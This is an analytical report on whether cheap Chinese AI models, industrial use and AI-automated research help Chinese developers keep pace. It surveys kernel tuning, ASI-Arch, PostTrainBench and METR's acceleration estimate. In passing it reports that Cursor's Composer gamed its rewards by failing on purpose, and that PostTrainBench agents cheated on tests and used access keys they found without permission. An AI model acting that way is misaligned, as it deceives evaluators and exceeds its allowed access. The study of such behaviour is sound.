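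Selling at low prices brings in little money for more compute. If DeepSeek and Anthropic both kept 30% of their revenue after serving costs, DeepSeek would have earned 26 cents on a million output tokens in July and Anthropic $15. DeepSeek would have had to sell 57 times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Zhipu's revenue for all of 2025 was $106 million, while Anthropic took in almost $1.4 billion in the third quarter alone.

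Serving customers also takes chips away from research, as Lin Junyang said of his team at Alibaba. Solar manufacturers could meet demand by building more factories, which lowered their costs, but Chinese AI developers can't easily buy more of the best chips. Users who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't use the developer's chips, but they usually don't pay the developer either.

Popular models can still bring in money from investors. Zhipu's market value peaked at more than $127 billion in the summer, when it could have raised over $6 billion by selling new shares worth 5% of the company. But this source of money is unreliable. Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot announced K3.

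Low serving costs are much more useful for research than low prices. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a very large number of answers, so a developer that can produce tokens cheaply can also train more cheaply. Its researchers can also run more experiments and more AI agents on the same chips. DeepSeek's efficient designs therefore increase its research capacity, whatever it charges customers. Its low prices mostly brought it more customers than it had chips to serve. By raising prices in August, it could earn more from the chips it had.

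## Whether wide use in industry makes the models better

Low prices earn Chinese developers little money, but they could pay off in another way if wide use made the models better. This hope rests on application density, meaning how many real uses of a technology an economy has, and so how much practical feedback its makers can get. China has an enormous number of factories, warehouses, shops and delivery routes where companies can try AI. For a developer to benefit, five things have to happen, and each can fail:

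1. Cheap models spread widely. This fails if companies run a pilot project and never trust AI with important work.
2. Use produces data and corrections, for example when an inspector overrules a model that called a part faulty. This fails if nobody records the outcome.
3. The developer gets the data. It gets nothing if the customer runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, and a law or contract may also forbid collection.
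4. The data improves the next model. It may not if it is full of errors or repeats what the model already knows.
5. The better model spreads further. This fails if a rival improves faster for other reasons.

Battery makers gain experience from every battery they make, so China's home market for electric cars helped them directly. An AI developer doesn't automatically learn anything from copies of its model that people have downloaded.

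The middle links multiply:

useful feedback = uses × share the developer can see × share it may train on × share with a clear result

The most widely used models don't necessarily learn the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer's models carry out 10 million tasks a day. A fifth of them run on its own servers, customers allow training on 30% of those, and 5% of the tasks it can train on have a clear result. The developer gets 30,000 useful training examples a day. A rival's models carry out only 2 million tasks a day, but all on its own servers. If its customers also allow training on 30% of them, and 20% of those have a clear result, the rival gets 120,000.

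### How much China uses AI

In August 2025, the Chinese government announced "AI+", a plan to spread AI through the economy. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a panel in Davos that the document doesn't mention chips or artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities). He said the plan aims for adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

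Those targets cover AI agents and "intelligent terminals", a category that includes new phones and computers. Chinese companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). China could therefore get much closer to its targets just because people replace their phones.

Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. The state planning commission puts the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In the same week, an industry ministry official said that just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, Global Times reports. The ministry's figure is more useful here because it counts companies in a defined group, while the commission's could include industries where only some companies use AI. A survey by the Chinese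 research organisation Shaqiu found that the share of companies using AI agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026).

The amount of use has grown even faster. The Fujian government (2026), citing the National Data Administration, reports that China's daily token use rose from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026. ByteDance's Doubao model alone passed 120 trillion a day by early April (Cheng Yu, 2026, *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*). If the two figures count the same thing, one company's service handles most of China's AI use, and much of that use may be unrelated to industry.

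For comparison, the telecoms company ZTE has more than 80 AI agents at its factory in Nanjing, which use over 9 billion tokens a day for supply-chain work. It would take more than 15,000 such factories to use 140 trillion tokens a day. The agents decide where each box should go and move materials closer to the production line overnight. Xinhua reports that the distance travelled to collect materials has fallen from more than 400 kilometres a month to about 160. This is a real gain for ZTE, but it doesn't show whether any model developer learned from the agents' use.

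Companies often adopt AI only superficially. In a global survey by the consultancy KPMG, 88% of organisations were building AI agents into their systems, but only 24% reported a return on several uses. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese state institute, told Xinhua that agents are still too unreliable for long tasks, which keeps them out of companies' core operations.

Experts also disagree about whether China is good at spreading technology. The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* argues that it is, because in cities such as Shenzhen the developers of a model work close to the companies that use it and quickly hear what went wrong. The essay acknowledges that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding concluded the opposite. Ding counted the institutions in each country with researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, which is a narrow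 measure of how well factories use AI.

### The "Two Loops" argument

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a detailed case for application density in March 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes two cycles that reinforce each other.

In the digital loop, Chinese companies publish their models' weights, other developers adapt the models, and everyone can build on the results. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, was a ByteDance model that writes captions for videos. ByteDance had adapted it from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which by then had more than 100,000 variants.

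In the physical loop, factories and robots use AI and produce data that isn't on the internet. The data improves the models, which can then do harder work. Small models connect the two loops. A factory can download an open model, train it on pictures of its own products and run it on a modest chip beside the production line. Luong therefore argues that American chip controls slow the training of the largest models but hardly affect this cycle.

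The evidence for the digital loop is much better than for the physical loop. For the physical loop, Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras supplied data for quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. The data helped that factory, but to help Chinese AI in general, the data would also have to reach a developer such as Alibaba and improve its next model.

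That step is difficult in China too. Data laws limit what apps such as WeChat can share with other developers, and Zhipu's Tang Jie wrote in 2025 that high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered". The government has tried to help by letting companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. This may encourage them to organise it, but it also gives them a reason to charge for it. The National Data Administration is working with 106 organisations that lead the development of industry datasets.

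Luong also claims that small models in factories may matter more to the economy than frontier models. Nvidia researchers estimate that small models can do most of the routine work inside AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. China could profit greatly from small models without getting any closer to the frontier.

### What comes back from users

Users of a downloaded model can still report problems. Lin Junyang told the Beijing conference that people in the open-source community had found that when a Qwen image-editing model removed a person from a picture, the rest of the picture shifted slightly. He said his team would never have thought to check for this, and that they largely fixed it in a later version.

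Tang gave a similar example, also in ChinaTalk's transcript. After Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users complained that it couldn't program a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies. Zhipu then collected a large number of programming environments and trained the model in them with reinforcement learning. The users' complaints identified a weakness, but Zhipu still had to gather the training material itself. A few observant users can identify such a weakness, so it doesn't take millions of installations.

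A developer that runs the model for its customers can see far more data, but often isn't allowed to train on it. OpenAI leaves data sharing off by default for organisations that use its API. Some can turn it on in exchange for free tokens, which suggests that OpenAI values the data.

Yao suggested that a company with 100,000 employees could avoid the problem of permission by learning from its own staff's work, whereas a start-up such as Anthropic has to buy coding data from a small number of suppliers. Tencent would then need good internal uses for AI more than a dense economy around it.

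### Robots and driverless taxis

Physical data matters most for robots, because the internet contains plenty of text but few records of how much force a hand needs to insert a plug. The Chinese robot companies AgiBot and Fourier have published training datasets that others can use. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, local governments have also paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise tasks, partly under human remote control.

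The boot camps are documented cases of people being paid to steer robots through exercises to collect training data. They suggest that ordinary factory work doesn't yet supply enough data, since there would otherwise be little reason to pay for the exercises.

Driverless taxis are a better example of how wide use could improve a model, because one company can build the driving model, run the cars and keep the recordings. *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) reports that, according to Baidu's chief financial officer, the company's taxis break even in Wuhan at a fare of 1 yuan ($0.15) per mile. If fares cover the fleet's costs, Baidu gets the driving data almost for free. Baidu can also afford both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with lasers, because Chinese factories make the sensors cheaply.

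A bigger fleet encounters rare situations sooner. Suppose one kind of near-accident happens once every million miles and each taxi drives 150 miles a day. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would record one about every seven days, and a fleet of 10,000 would record one about every 16 hours. Baidu probably trains on such recordings, but its Wuhan figures cover only fares and costs. Even if it does, the recordings would mainly improve driving.

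### Seedance and the videos ByteDance didn't use

ByteDance seems an ideal case for application density. It owns Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and makes Seedance, a model that generates video. Douyin's enormous collection of clips might seem to explain why Seedance 2.0 did so well in 2026.

ByteDance used almost no Douyin data to train its video model Seedance, according to Cheng Zi in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, an article based on interviews by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr. It instead bought large amounts of film and television footage and used language models to break it down into scripts and storyboards. The team also simulated or recorded video games. More than 1,000 people evaluated data for Seedance, compared with a dozen or so core algorithm engineers.

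These details come mostly from anonymous sources, and ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's training data or methods, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes. ByteDance said it fine-tuned the first version on a small, carefully chosen set of examples, then trained it with several models that score videos according to human preferences (*Seedance 1.0*, 2025). People's judgements therefore helped train the model, but they may not have come from customers.

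Cheng Zi reports that the data team also collects user feedback so that engineers can quickly spot anything that could improve the model. This is the best evidence that use improves Seedance, though nobody has published how much it helps.

The competition between Seedance and Kling, a rival model from Kuaishou, is a better test, and it suggests that having more customer data is not decisive. Kling once held nearly 80% of the video generation market, according to a marketing manager in the industry, but Seedance 2.0 quickly took almost 70% of use on one video platform after its release. People close to ByteDance credit a larger model and richer training data. A former Kuaishou insider said Kling's focus on profit had reduced investment in its next model.

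Seedance also spread despite costing about 1 yuan per second of video, nearly double the price of Chinese rivals. Customers who wanted its full abilities had to commit to spending 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) a year. They accepted this because a 100-minute drama costs 50,000–100,000 yuan to make with AI, a tenth of the cost of filming it.

The documented part of ByteDance's cycle is commercial. Studios pay for Seedance, their dramas attract viewers to ByteDance's apps, and the viewers bring in advertising. This money can pay for the next model, but any company with a very good product can do the same.

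### Customers who pay little and use a lot of compute

Chinese companies routinely build their own tools instead of paying for software. Yao said they are less willing to pay for it than American firms are. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, put the Chinese software market at about a quarter of America's $237 billion. The investor Jun Xu told them that demand for AI is lower where office workers earn less, because AI can save less money on their wages.

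A company that builds its own tool on a downloaded model gives the model's developer neither revenue nor feedback data. Ngai and Leung add that large companies, especially state-owned ones, tend to value headcount and resist automation, so some of the biggest potential users may be slow to adopt AI.

Customers who use the developer's own service can take up compute that the developer needs for research. They used most of the compute of Lin's team at Alibaba, while he believed OpenAI and others were putting a huge amount into research on the next generation of models. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute overall as China.

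Suppose a Chinese developer has 100 units of compute and uses 80 to serve customers, while an American one has 1,000 and uses half to serve customers. The Chinese developer has 20 units left for research and the American one has 500, or 25 times as much. If the Chinese developer's customers need 10% more compute, its research compute falls from 20 units to 12. The extra feedback would have to make each remaining unit about 1.7 times as productive to make up for the loss.

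By mid-2026, Chinese developers had learned to cope with the shortage, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. They still wanted more advanced chips, and their engineers were spending time adapting models to Chinese chips. Lin's problem was therefore easier to manage but still unsolved.

### What American companies learn from programmers

The clearest documented case of the whole chain comes from an American company. Cursor makes a coding assistant with its own model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains it on real use:

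1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they keep the model's changes to their code.
3. It adjusts the model and tests the new version for unexpected weaknesses.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a test with real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

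Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model had used a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues caught both problems and changed the rewards. A factory that trained a model on its inspectors' reactions would need to watch for similar problems.

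Cursor, an American company, later built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor could keep the feedback from its users, so Moonshot may not get that data. Moonshot may also lose Cursor as a customer, because Cursor has begun training a much larger model from scratch with the AI company SpaceXAI.

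Chinese developers can collect this kind of feedback from programmers who use their own services, but American coding tools seem to have far more users. In December 2025, GitHub Copilot's website had 304 million visits and Baidu Comate's had 1.85 million, according to Luong. Website visits are a rough measure of use, because programmers mostly use these tools inside other software. China's industry ministry wants to develop better AI coding tools by 2028 (People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge*, 2026), which could bring Chinese developers more of this feedback.

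### Learning through the physical world

Many Chinese researchers instead expect AI to improve itself by acting in the world and learning from the results. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has described building a "brain" that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet. The system would predict what will happen, act, and use the result to update itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI can't keep improving itself from a fixed dataset, because it contains only what people have already expressed.

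Qian finds similar ideas among company founders, professors and scientists at state-backed laboratories, though they don't agree on a single plan. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to learn first from people, then by acting in virtual worlds, and finally in the physical world. DeepSeek works on models that handle images and sound but has shown no clear interest in robots.

Qian points out that the theory suits China's circumstances. It makes factories and robots more important and the shortage of chips less important. American companies, which have many chips and fewer factories, favour a theory in which software matters most, but neither side's preference is evidence that its theory is right.

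Physical learning is also slow. If a robot needs one minute per attempt, 1,000 robots can make at most 1.44 million attempts a day, and doubling that means buying another 1,000. A coding model can make more attempts on the same chips when its software becomes more efficient. Qian therefore expects the Chinese cycle to take much longer than the months many American executives talk about.

Factory data also seems unlikely to help a model do AI research. AI researchers write code, choose experiments and interpret the results, and a model learns little about any of these from pictures of faulty parts. Agents that run warehouses may learn to plan and use tools over many steps, which could be useful elsewhere. Better inspection could also help indirectly if it raised the yield of Chinese chip factories. Both effects are plausible, but the documented benefits so far are shorter trips through a warehouse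 and fewer repairs.

Lin hopes that AI will one day direct robots in laboratories, because even a successful system such as AlphaFold can't transform drug development while people still have to do slow physical experiments. Robots could remove this bottleneck in biology or materials science. Most experiments in AI research already run on computers, so they need compute rather than robots.

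## Chinese work on AI that improves AI

AI can also speed up AI research directly, by doing some of the work itself. Chinese companies and universities have published results of this kind since 2025. The claims range from AI writing most of a company's code to AI inventing new neural networks, and they leave very different amounts of work to people. A ladder with five rungs makes them easier to compare:

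1. AI writes code that researchers ask for.
2. AI tunes the software that runs on the chips, so the same chips do more work.
3. AI runs experiments. It starts training runs, fixes what breaks and compares the results.
4. AI chooses the research questions.
5. AI trains its own successor, a better general model that can then do all of this again.

Only the top rung is full recursive self-improvement, but the lower ones can already save researchers time or compute. An AI system may also reach a high rung only at small scale, for instance if it can train a tiny model but not a large one.

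### Writing code

Qian reports that in February 2026 MiniMax claimed AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, meaning code just added to the company's shared codebase. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that a few months later Anthropic gave the same share for Claude, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding tool, Claude Code.

The two companies could gain different amounts from AI even if it writes equal shares of their code, because the figures leave out how hard the code was to write and how long people spent checking it. The share of code AI writes is also larger than the share of time it saves, because engineers do other work too. If engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code and AI now does 80% of that part instantly, they save 32% of their time and can get about 1.5 times as much done. They would be five times as productive only if writing code had been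 their whole job.

### Why faster kernels stretch scarce chips

AI models run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A model runs many such operations for every token.

A GPU can calculate far faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory, so a poorly written kernel leaves most of the chip idle. A better kernel splits the work into pieces that fit into the chip's fast local memory, carries out several operations on each piece before storing it, and fetches the next piece while it does so. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) credits methods like these with a record 580 tokens per second from one of Alibaba's models.

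How much compute a faster kernel saves depends on how much of the chips' time the old one took:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

Here f is the old kernel's share of total time and s is the new kernel's speed divided by the old one's. If a kernel takes 30% of the time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job runs 1.37 times as fast, so 1,000 chips do the work of 1,370. If it takes only 10% of the time, the same speedup makes the whole job about 10% faster.

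Engineers have spent years tuning kernels for Nvidia's chips. Far fewer people have written software for Chinese chips, which Yao counted among China's weaknesses. A model that writes good kernels for an unfamiliar chip could therefore be especially valuable to Chinese developers.

### Alibaba's 35-hour run

In a test, Alibaba asked its model Qwen3.7-Max to speed up a kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The test used the M890, a new chip from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. The model received a task description, an existing kernel and a script for measuring results, but no documentation or example kernels for the chip, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Stack Completes*.

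Qwen3.7-Max worked alone for about 35 hours and tested 432 versions of a kernel. An early version ran at a third of the existing kernel's speed. The model reached 5.4 times the existing kernel's speed after five hours and ten times after a last redesign near the end. In the same setup, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 reached 7.3 times, Kimi K2.6 five times and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3.3 times, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*. Alibaba's previous model, Qwen3.6-Plus, achieved almost no speedup. Much of the difference arose because some models stopped working long before the end.

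The tenfold gain is relative to the kernel Alibaba supplied. If nobody had tuned that kernel for the M890, a good engineer might also have made it several times faster. Alibaba ran the test itself, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that independent benchmarks had not yet confirmed the result. Alibaba also reports that Qwen3.7-Max wrote a faster kernel than the reference in 96% of level 3 tasks on KernelBench, a public test of kernel writing, just behind Anthropic. That score counts small improvements as well as large ones.

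According to SendTech Times' *China's AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test*, MiniMax said its M3 model took about 24 hours to tune an important matrix-multiplication kernel for Nvidia chips, a job that would take a human team up to two weeks. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University also built an agent for Nvidia kernels.

AI is unusually well suited to improving kernels, because a computer can quickly check whether a new version gives the right answer and how fast it runs. People still choose the kernel and write the test. Within those limits, the kernel work is the most convincing Chinese evidence on the lower rungs, and it eases a shortage that Chinese companies face.

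### Running experiments

MiniMax released M2.7 on 18 March 2026 and described it as the company's first model to take part deeply in its own development. A researcher on the company's reinforcement-learning team discusses an idea with the model, which then looks up earlier work, prepares the data, starts the experiment, reads the logs and fixes errors. People step in for critical decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 handles 30–50% of this workflow. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) reports that the figure applies only to certain research scenarios.

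Even if the model's share of the work took no human time, the team could run at most 1.4 to 2 times as many experiments, by the same formula as for kernels. It would also need enough chips to run them.

In another project, M2.7 worked without supervision on the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Over more than 100 rounds, it analyzed failures, changed the code, tested the result, and kept or reversed the change. It found better settings for how the model chooses words, wrote more specific instructions, and added a check to detect when the model is stuck in a loop. Performance on MiniMax's internal programming tests improved by 30%, though the underlying model stayed the same.

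MiniMax also tested M2.7 on 22 machine-learning competitions from an OpenAI test set, in three 24-hour runs. M2.7 earned medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 and less than GPT-5.4 (71.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (75.7%).

M2.7 was better than the model before it, but MiniMax's announcement doesn't include an estimate of how good M2.7 would have been if it hadn't helped with its own development. This account shows that AI does a lot of the work on experiments at MiniMax, but not how much faster the company's models improve as a result.

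### A hundred network designs in two days

The most eye-catching Chinese claim comes from the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. According to Qian, the institute said in September 2025 that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The description fits ASI-Arch, which discovered 105 designs according to *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

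ASI-Arch looked for better forms of linear attention. In standard attention, a model compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes four times as much work. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead, which makes long texts much cheaper but loses some information. The system worked in a cycle:

1. One AI agent proposed a design and wrote the code, drawing on earlier results and on notes from about 100 research papers.
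2. Other agents rejected designs that were faulty or too similar to earlier ones.
3. The system trained a very small model with the new design, and an agent fixed errors along the way.
4. Another agent analysed the results for the next round.

It ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention. The researchers then tested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters, and 105 passed.

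The whole project took about 20,000 chip-hours. Finishing it in two days would require more than 400 chips running nonstop, but at $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $40,000, which even a small company can afford.

ASI-Arch belongs on the third rung because it chose what to try next, but people chose the problem, the starting point and the scoring rule. An AI judge attributed about half of its ideas to human research papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments, and 10% to original thinking. Original ideas were rarer among the 105 best designs, which mostly combined proven components.

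The system also depended on American AI, as the original search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues later ran two shorter searches with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The results were similar to each other, so Chinese models can evidently do this work now.

### Did the designs hold up?

The researchers evaluated five of the designs at 1.3 billion parameters, using some tests that had guided the search and some new ones.

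| Network | Tests used in the search | New tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (starting point) | 55.8% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| Mamba2 (human design) | 56.5% | 44.6% | 51.4% |
| Average of the five AI designs | 56.5% | 45.0% | 51.6% |
| Best AI design | 57.3% | 45.0% | 52.0% |

The best design beat DeltaNet by about one point overall, almost three times Mamba2's margin. But nearly all of this lead came from the tests used to guide the search. On the new tests, it gained only a quarter of a point. This problem is common when researchers pick the best of many candidates, because some of the winners were lucky on the tests used to select them.

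The AI designs also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have been trained on roughly a fifth to a half more text, which might have closed much of the gap. A company short of chips would have little reason to switch for such a small gain.

The amount of training is also unclear. The paper gives 15 billion tokens for the largest models, but *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same results, gives 100 billion.

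An American project from October 2026 set stricter conditions than ASI-Arch. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as dynamical systems, and allowed them 80 rounds of research. The researchers rejected designs that took at least 1.2 times as long to train as the starting point, whereas ASI-Arch stopped only those that took more than twice as long. They also trained designs that needed more computation on less text, so that all designs used the same amount of compute.

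The team's best design still beat its starting point, a successor to DeltaNet, in every category at 1.3 billion parameters. AI agents can therefore find designs that pass a larger and fairer test. The newer model may partly explain why the Americans needed 80 rounds instead of 1,773, but they also used larger experiments, which give more reliable results.

### Better data and training methods

ASI-Evolve, which shares its lead author with ASI-Arch, extended the approach to training data and algorithms. For data, the system wrote rules for cleaning web text, tried them on samples and revised them. The researchers then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1% over 18 tests, compared with 40.2% for those trained on the original text and 42.4% for those trained on DCLM, the best human-prepared dataset.

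Four of the 18 tests account for almost 90% of the improvement. All four are multiple-choice, and the model trained on the original text did little better on them than guessing. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects and offers four choices per question, it scored 27%, while the model trained on the cleaned text scored 46%. The cleaned text may have taught the model more facts, but it may also have helped it learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. Scores fell slightly on several other tests.

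For algorithms, the system tried to improve on GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used to train R1. One idea was to compare each answer with every other answer in the group instead of with the group's average. Ten candidates beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters, and three kept a clear advantage at 14 billion. The best score on the 2024 AIME, the maths exam on which R1 had matched o1, rose from 20% to 32%, which amounts to three or four more correct answers out of 30.

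These results cover a wider range of AI research than ASI-Arch did, and the gains are larger. But Xu and colleagues tested the improvements separately, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 200 times that size, and ideas that help small models often do nothing for large ones. The experiments did not produce a better general model. According to SendTech Times, the lead author, Weixian Xu, has warned that AI may be speeding up the discovery of ideas without proving that they are meaningful solutions.

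### Can models train other models?

PostTrainBench tests the skills that the fifth rung requires. An AI agent gets a small base model that has only been pretrained, a target test, one GPU and ten hours. It has to find or create training data and train the model to score as high as it can on the target test. The 28 tasks pair each of four small models with each of seven tests in areas such as maths, coding and medicine.

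*PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, while versions trained by the small models' own developers scored 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate data.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare newer models on a revised version of the benchmark. They ran some of the tests themselves and took other scores from the official leaderboard or developers' reports.

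| Agent | Country | Score | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | China | 36.4% | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 33.8% | Leaderboard or developer |
| Kimi K3 | China | 32.0% | Leaderboard or developer |
| RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | China | 30.0% | Gao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 29.5% | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 28.6% | Leaderboard or developer |
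| GPT-5.5 | US | 27.8% | Gao and colleagues |

The untrained base models score 7.5%, so Kimi K3 closed 56% of the gap between them and the developers' own versions, and Opus 4.8 closed 60%. On this test, the best Chinese models scored about as well as American models from the first half of 2026.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the Chinese models do against the American ones. Gao and colleagues ran DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models at maximum reasoning effort but GPT-5.5 at medium. DeepSeek's model also used a larger model as a teacher in 10 of its 28 tasks, a form of distillation that the rules allow and that GPT-5.5 never tried. The newest American model in the table, Opus 4.8, came out in May, and several stronger American models have come out since.

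Still, almost half of the training attempts by DeepSeek's model led to an improvement, compared with about a fifth of GPT-5.5's. If this held for larger projects, it would matter a great deal to companies with little compute, because failed experiments use up chip time.

### Teaching the skill of research

Gao and colleagues, from ByteDance and three universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, developed RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B. They wanted to build research skill into a model instead of relying on detailed instructions.

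The team converted research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks, each of which asks an agent to improve a small model. Frontier models attempted the tasks, and the team kept 324 sessions in which the agent had avoided typical mistakes and its model had really improved. One typical mistake was to set the end-of-text marker incorrectly, which left the trained model unable to stop writing. The team then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on records of the 324 sessions.

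The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench and overtook GPT-5.5. On a shorter version of the test, it scored 53% when the team filtered the practice sessions for both good behaviour and good results, but only 31% when they filtered for behaviour alone and 26% for results alone. Even with both filters, it made no progress on competition maths, because few of the practice sessions on hard maths had been successful enough to learn from.

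This is distillation applied to research skill, and it helps followers. A few hundred well-chosen examples were enough for a fairly small model to match much larger ones on this kind of task. But the task is narrow, and the follower still needs stronger models to produce the examples.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not reached recursive self-improvement. Their model trains other models with at most 4 billion parameters. It has not yet trained its own successor, though they plan to try this.

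### What Chinese researchers expect

Earlier in 2026, Qian noted that neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai Innovation Institute described its work as recursive self-improvement. Chinese researchers have since discussed it much more openly. At a state-backed technology forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted that "self-evolution" would dominate the field within a year and said a practical path to it already existed (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). She had previously expected it to take three to five years but now expected one to two, according to SendTech Times.

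Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie of Zhipu considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence but also sees new risks for human oversight. Yao, who told the Beijing panel in January that self-improvement was already under way, expected it to be gradual. None of these views rules out learning through robots, which other Chinese researchers consider essential.

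In September, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called "The Last AI Built by Humans". It has five levels, which measure how much of the improvement process AI controls, as The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) explains:

- At Level 1, AI carries out improvements that people have designed.
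- At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
- At Levels 3 and 4, it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt after its release.
- At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. About three-quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and 29 (5.9%) were at Level 5. A paper can qualify for Level 5 because its system changes its own method of improvement, even if the gains are small or soon stop, so the count doesn't mean that 29 working systems can keep improving themselves. Lasting gains over several generations of models remain an unsolved problem.

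The researchers consider coding the clearest route, because software tests give immediate feedback, while testing in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. Even at Level 5, people could set the goals, protect the tests, control access to resources and block a release.

The roadmap ranks AI systems by how much control they have over their own improvement, not by how fast they improve. An AI that redesigns its own training may improve slowly if each experiment takes weeks, while a Level 1 AI, which only follows researchers' instructions, could still help a company with plenty of chips pull ahead quickly. Under OpenAI's safety rules, by contrast, it is a warning sign if progress between model generations takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

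## Whether followers can keep pace when AI speeds up research

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research at a leading AI company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

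A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's scores rose at a fairly steady rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Since then they have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

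The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR wouldn't be surprised if the real figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. All these numbers come from tasks with clear answers, so they may not apply to messier work.

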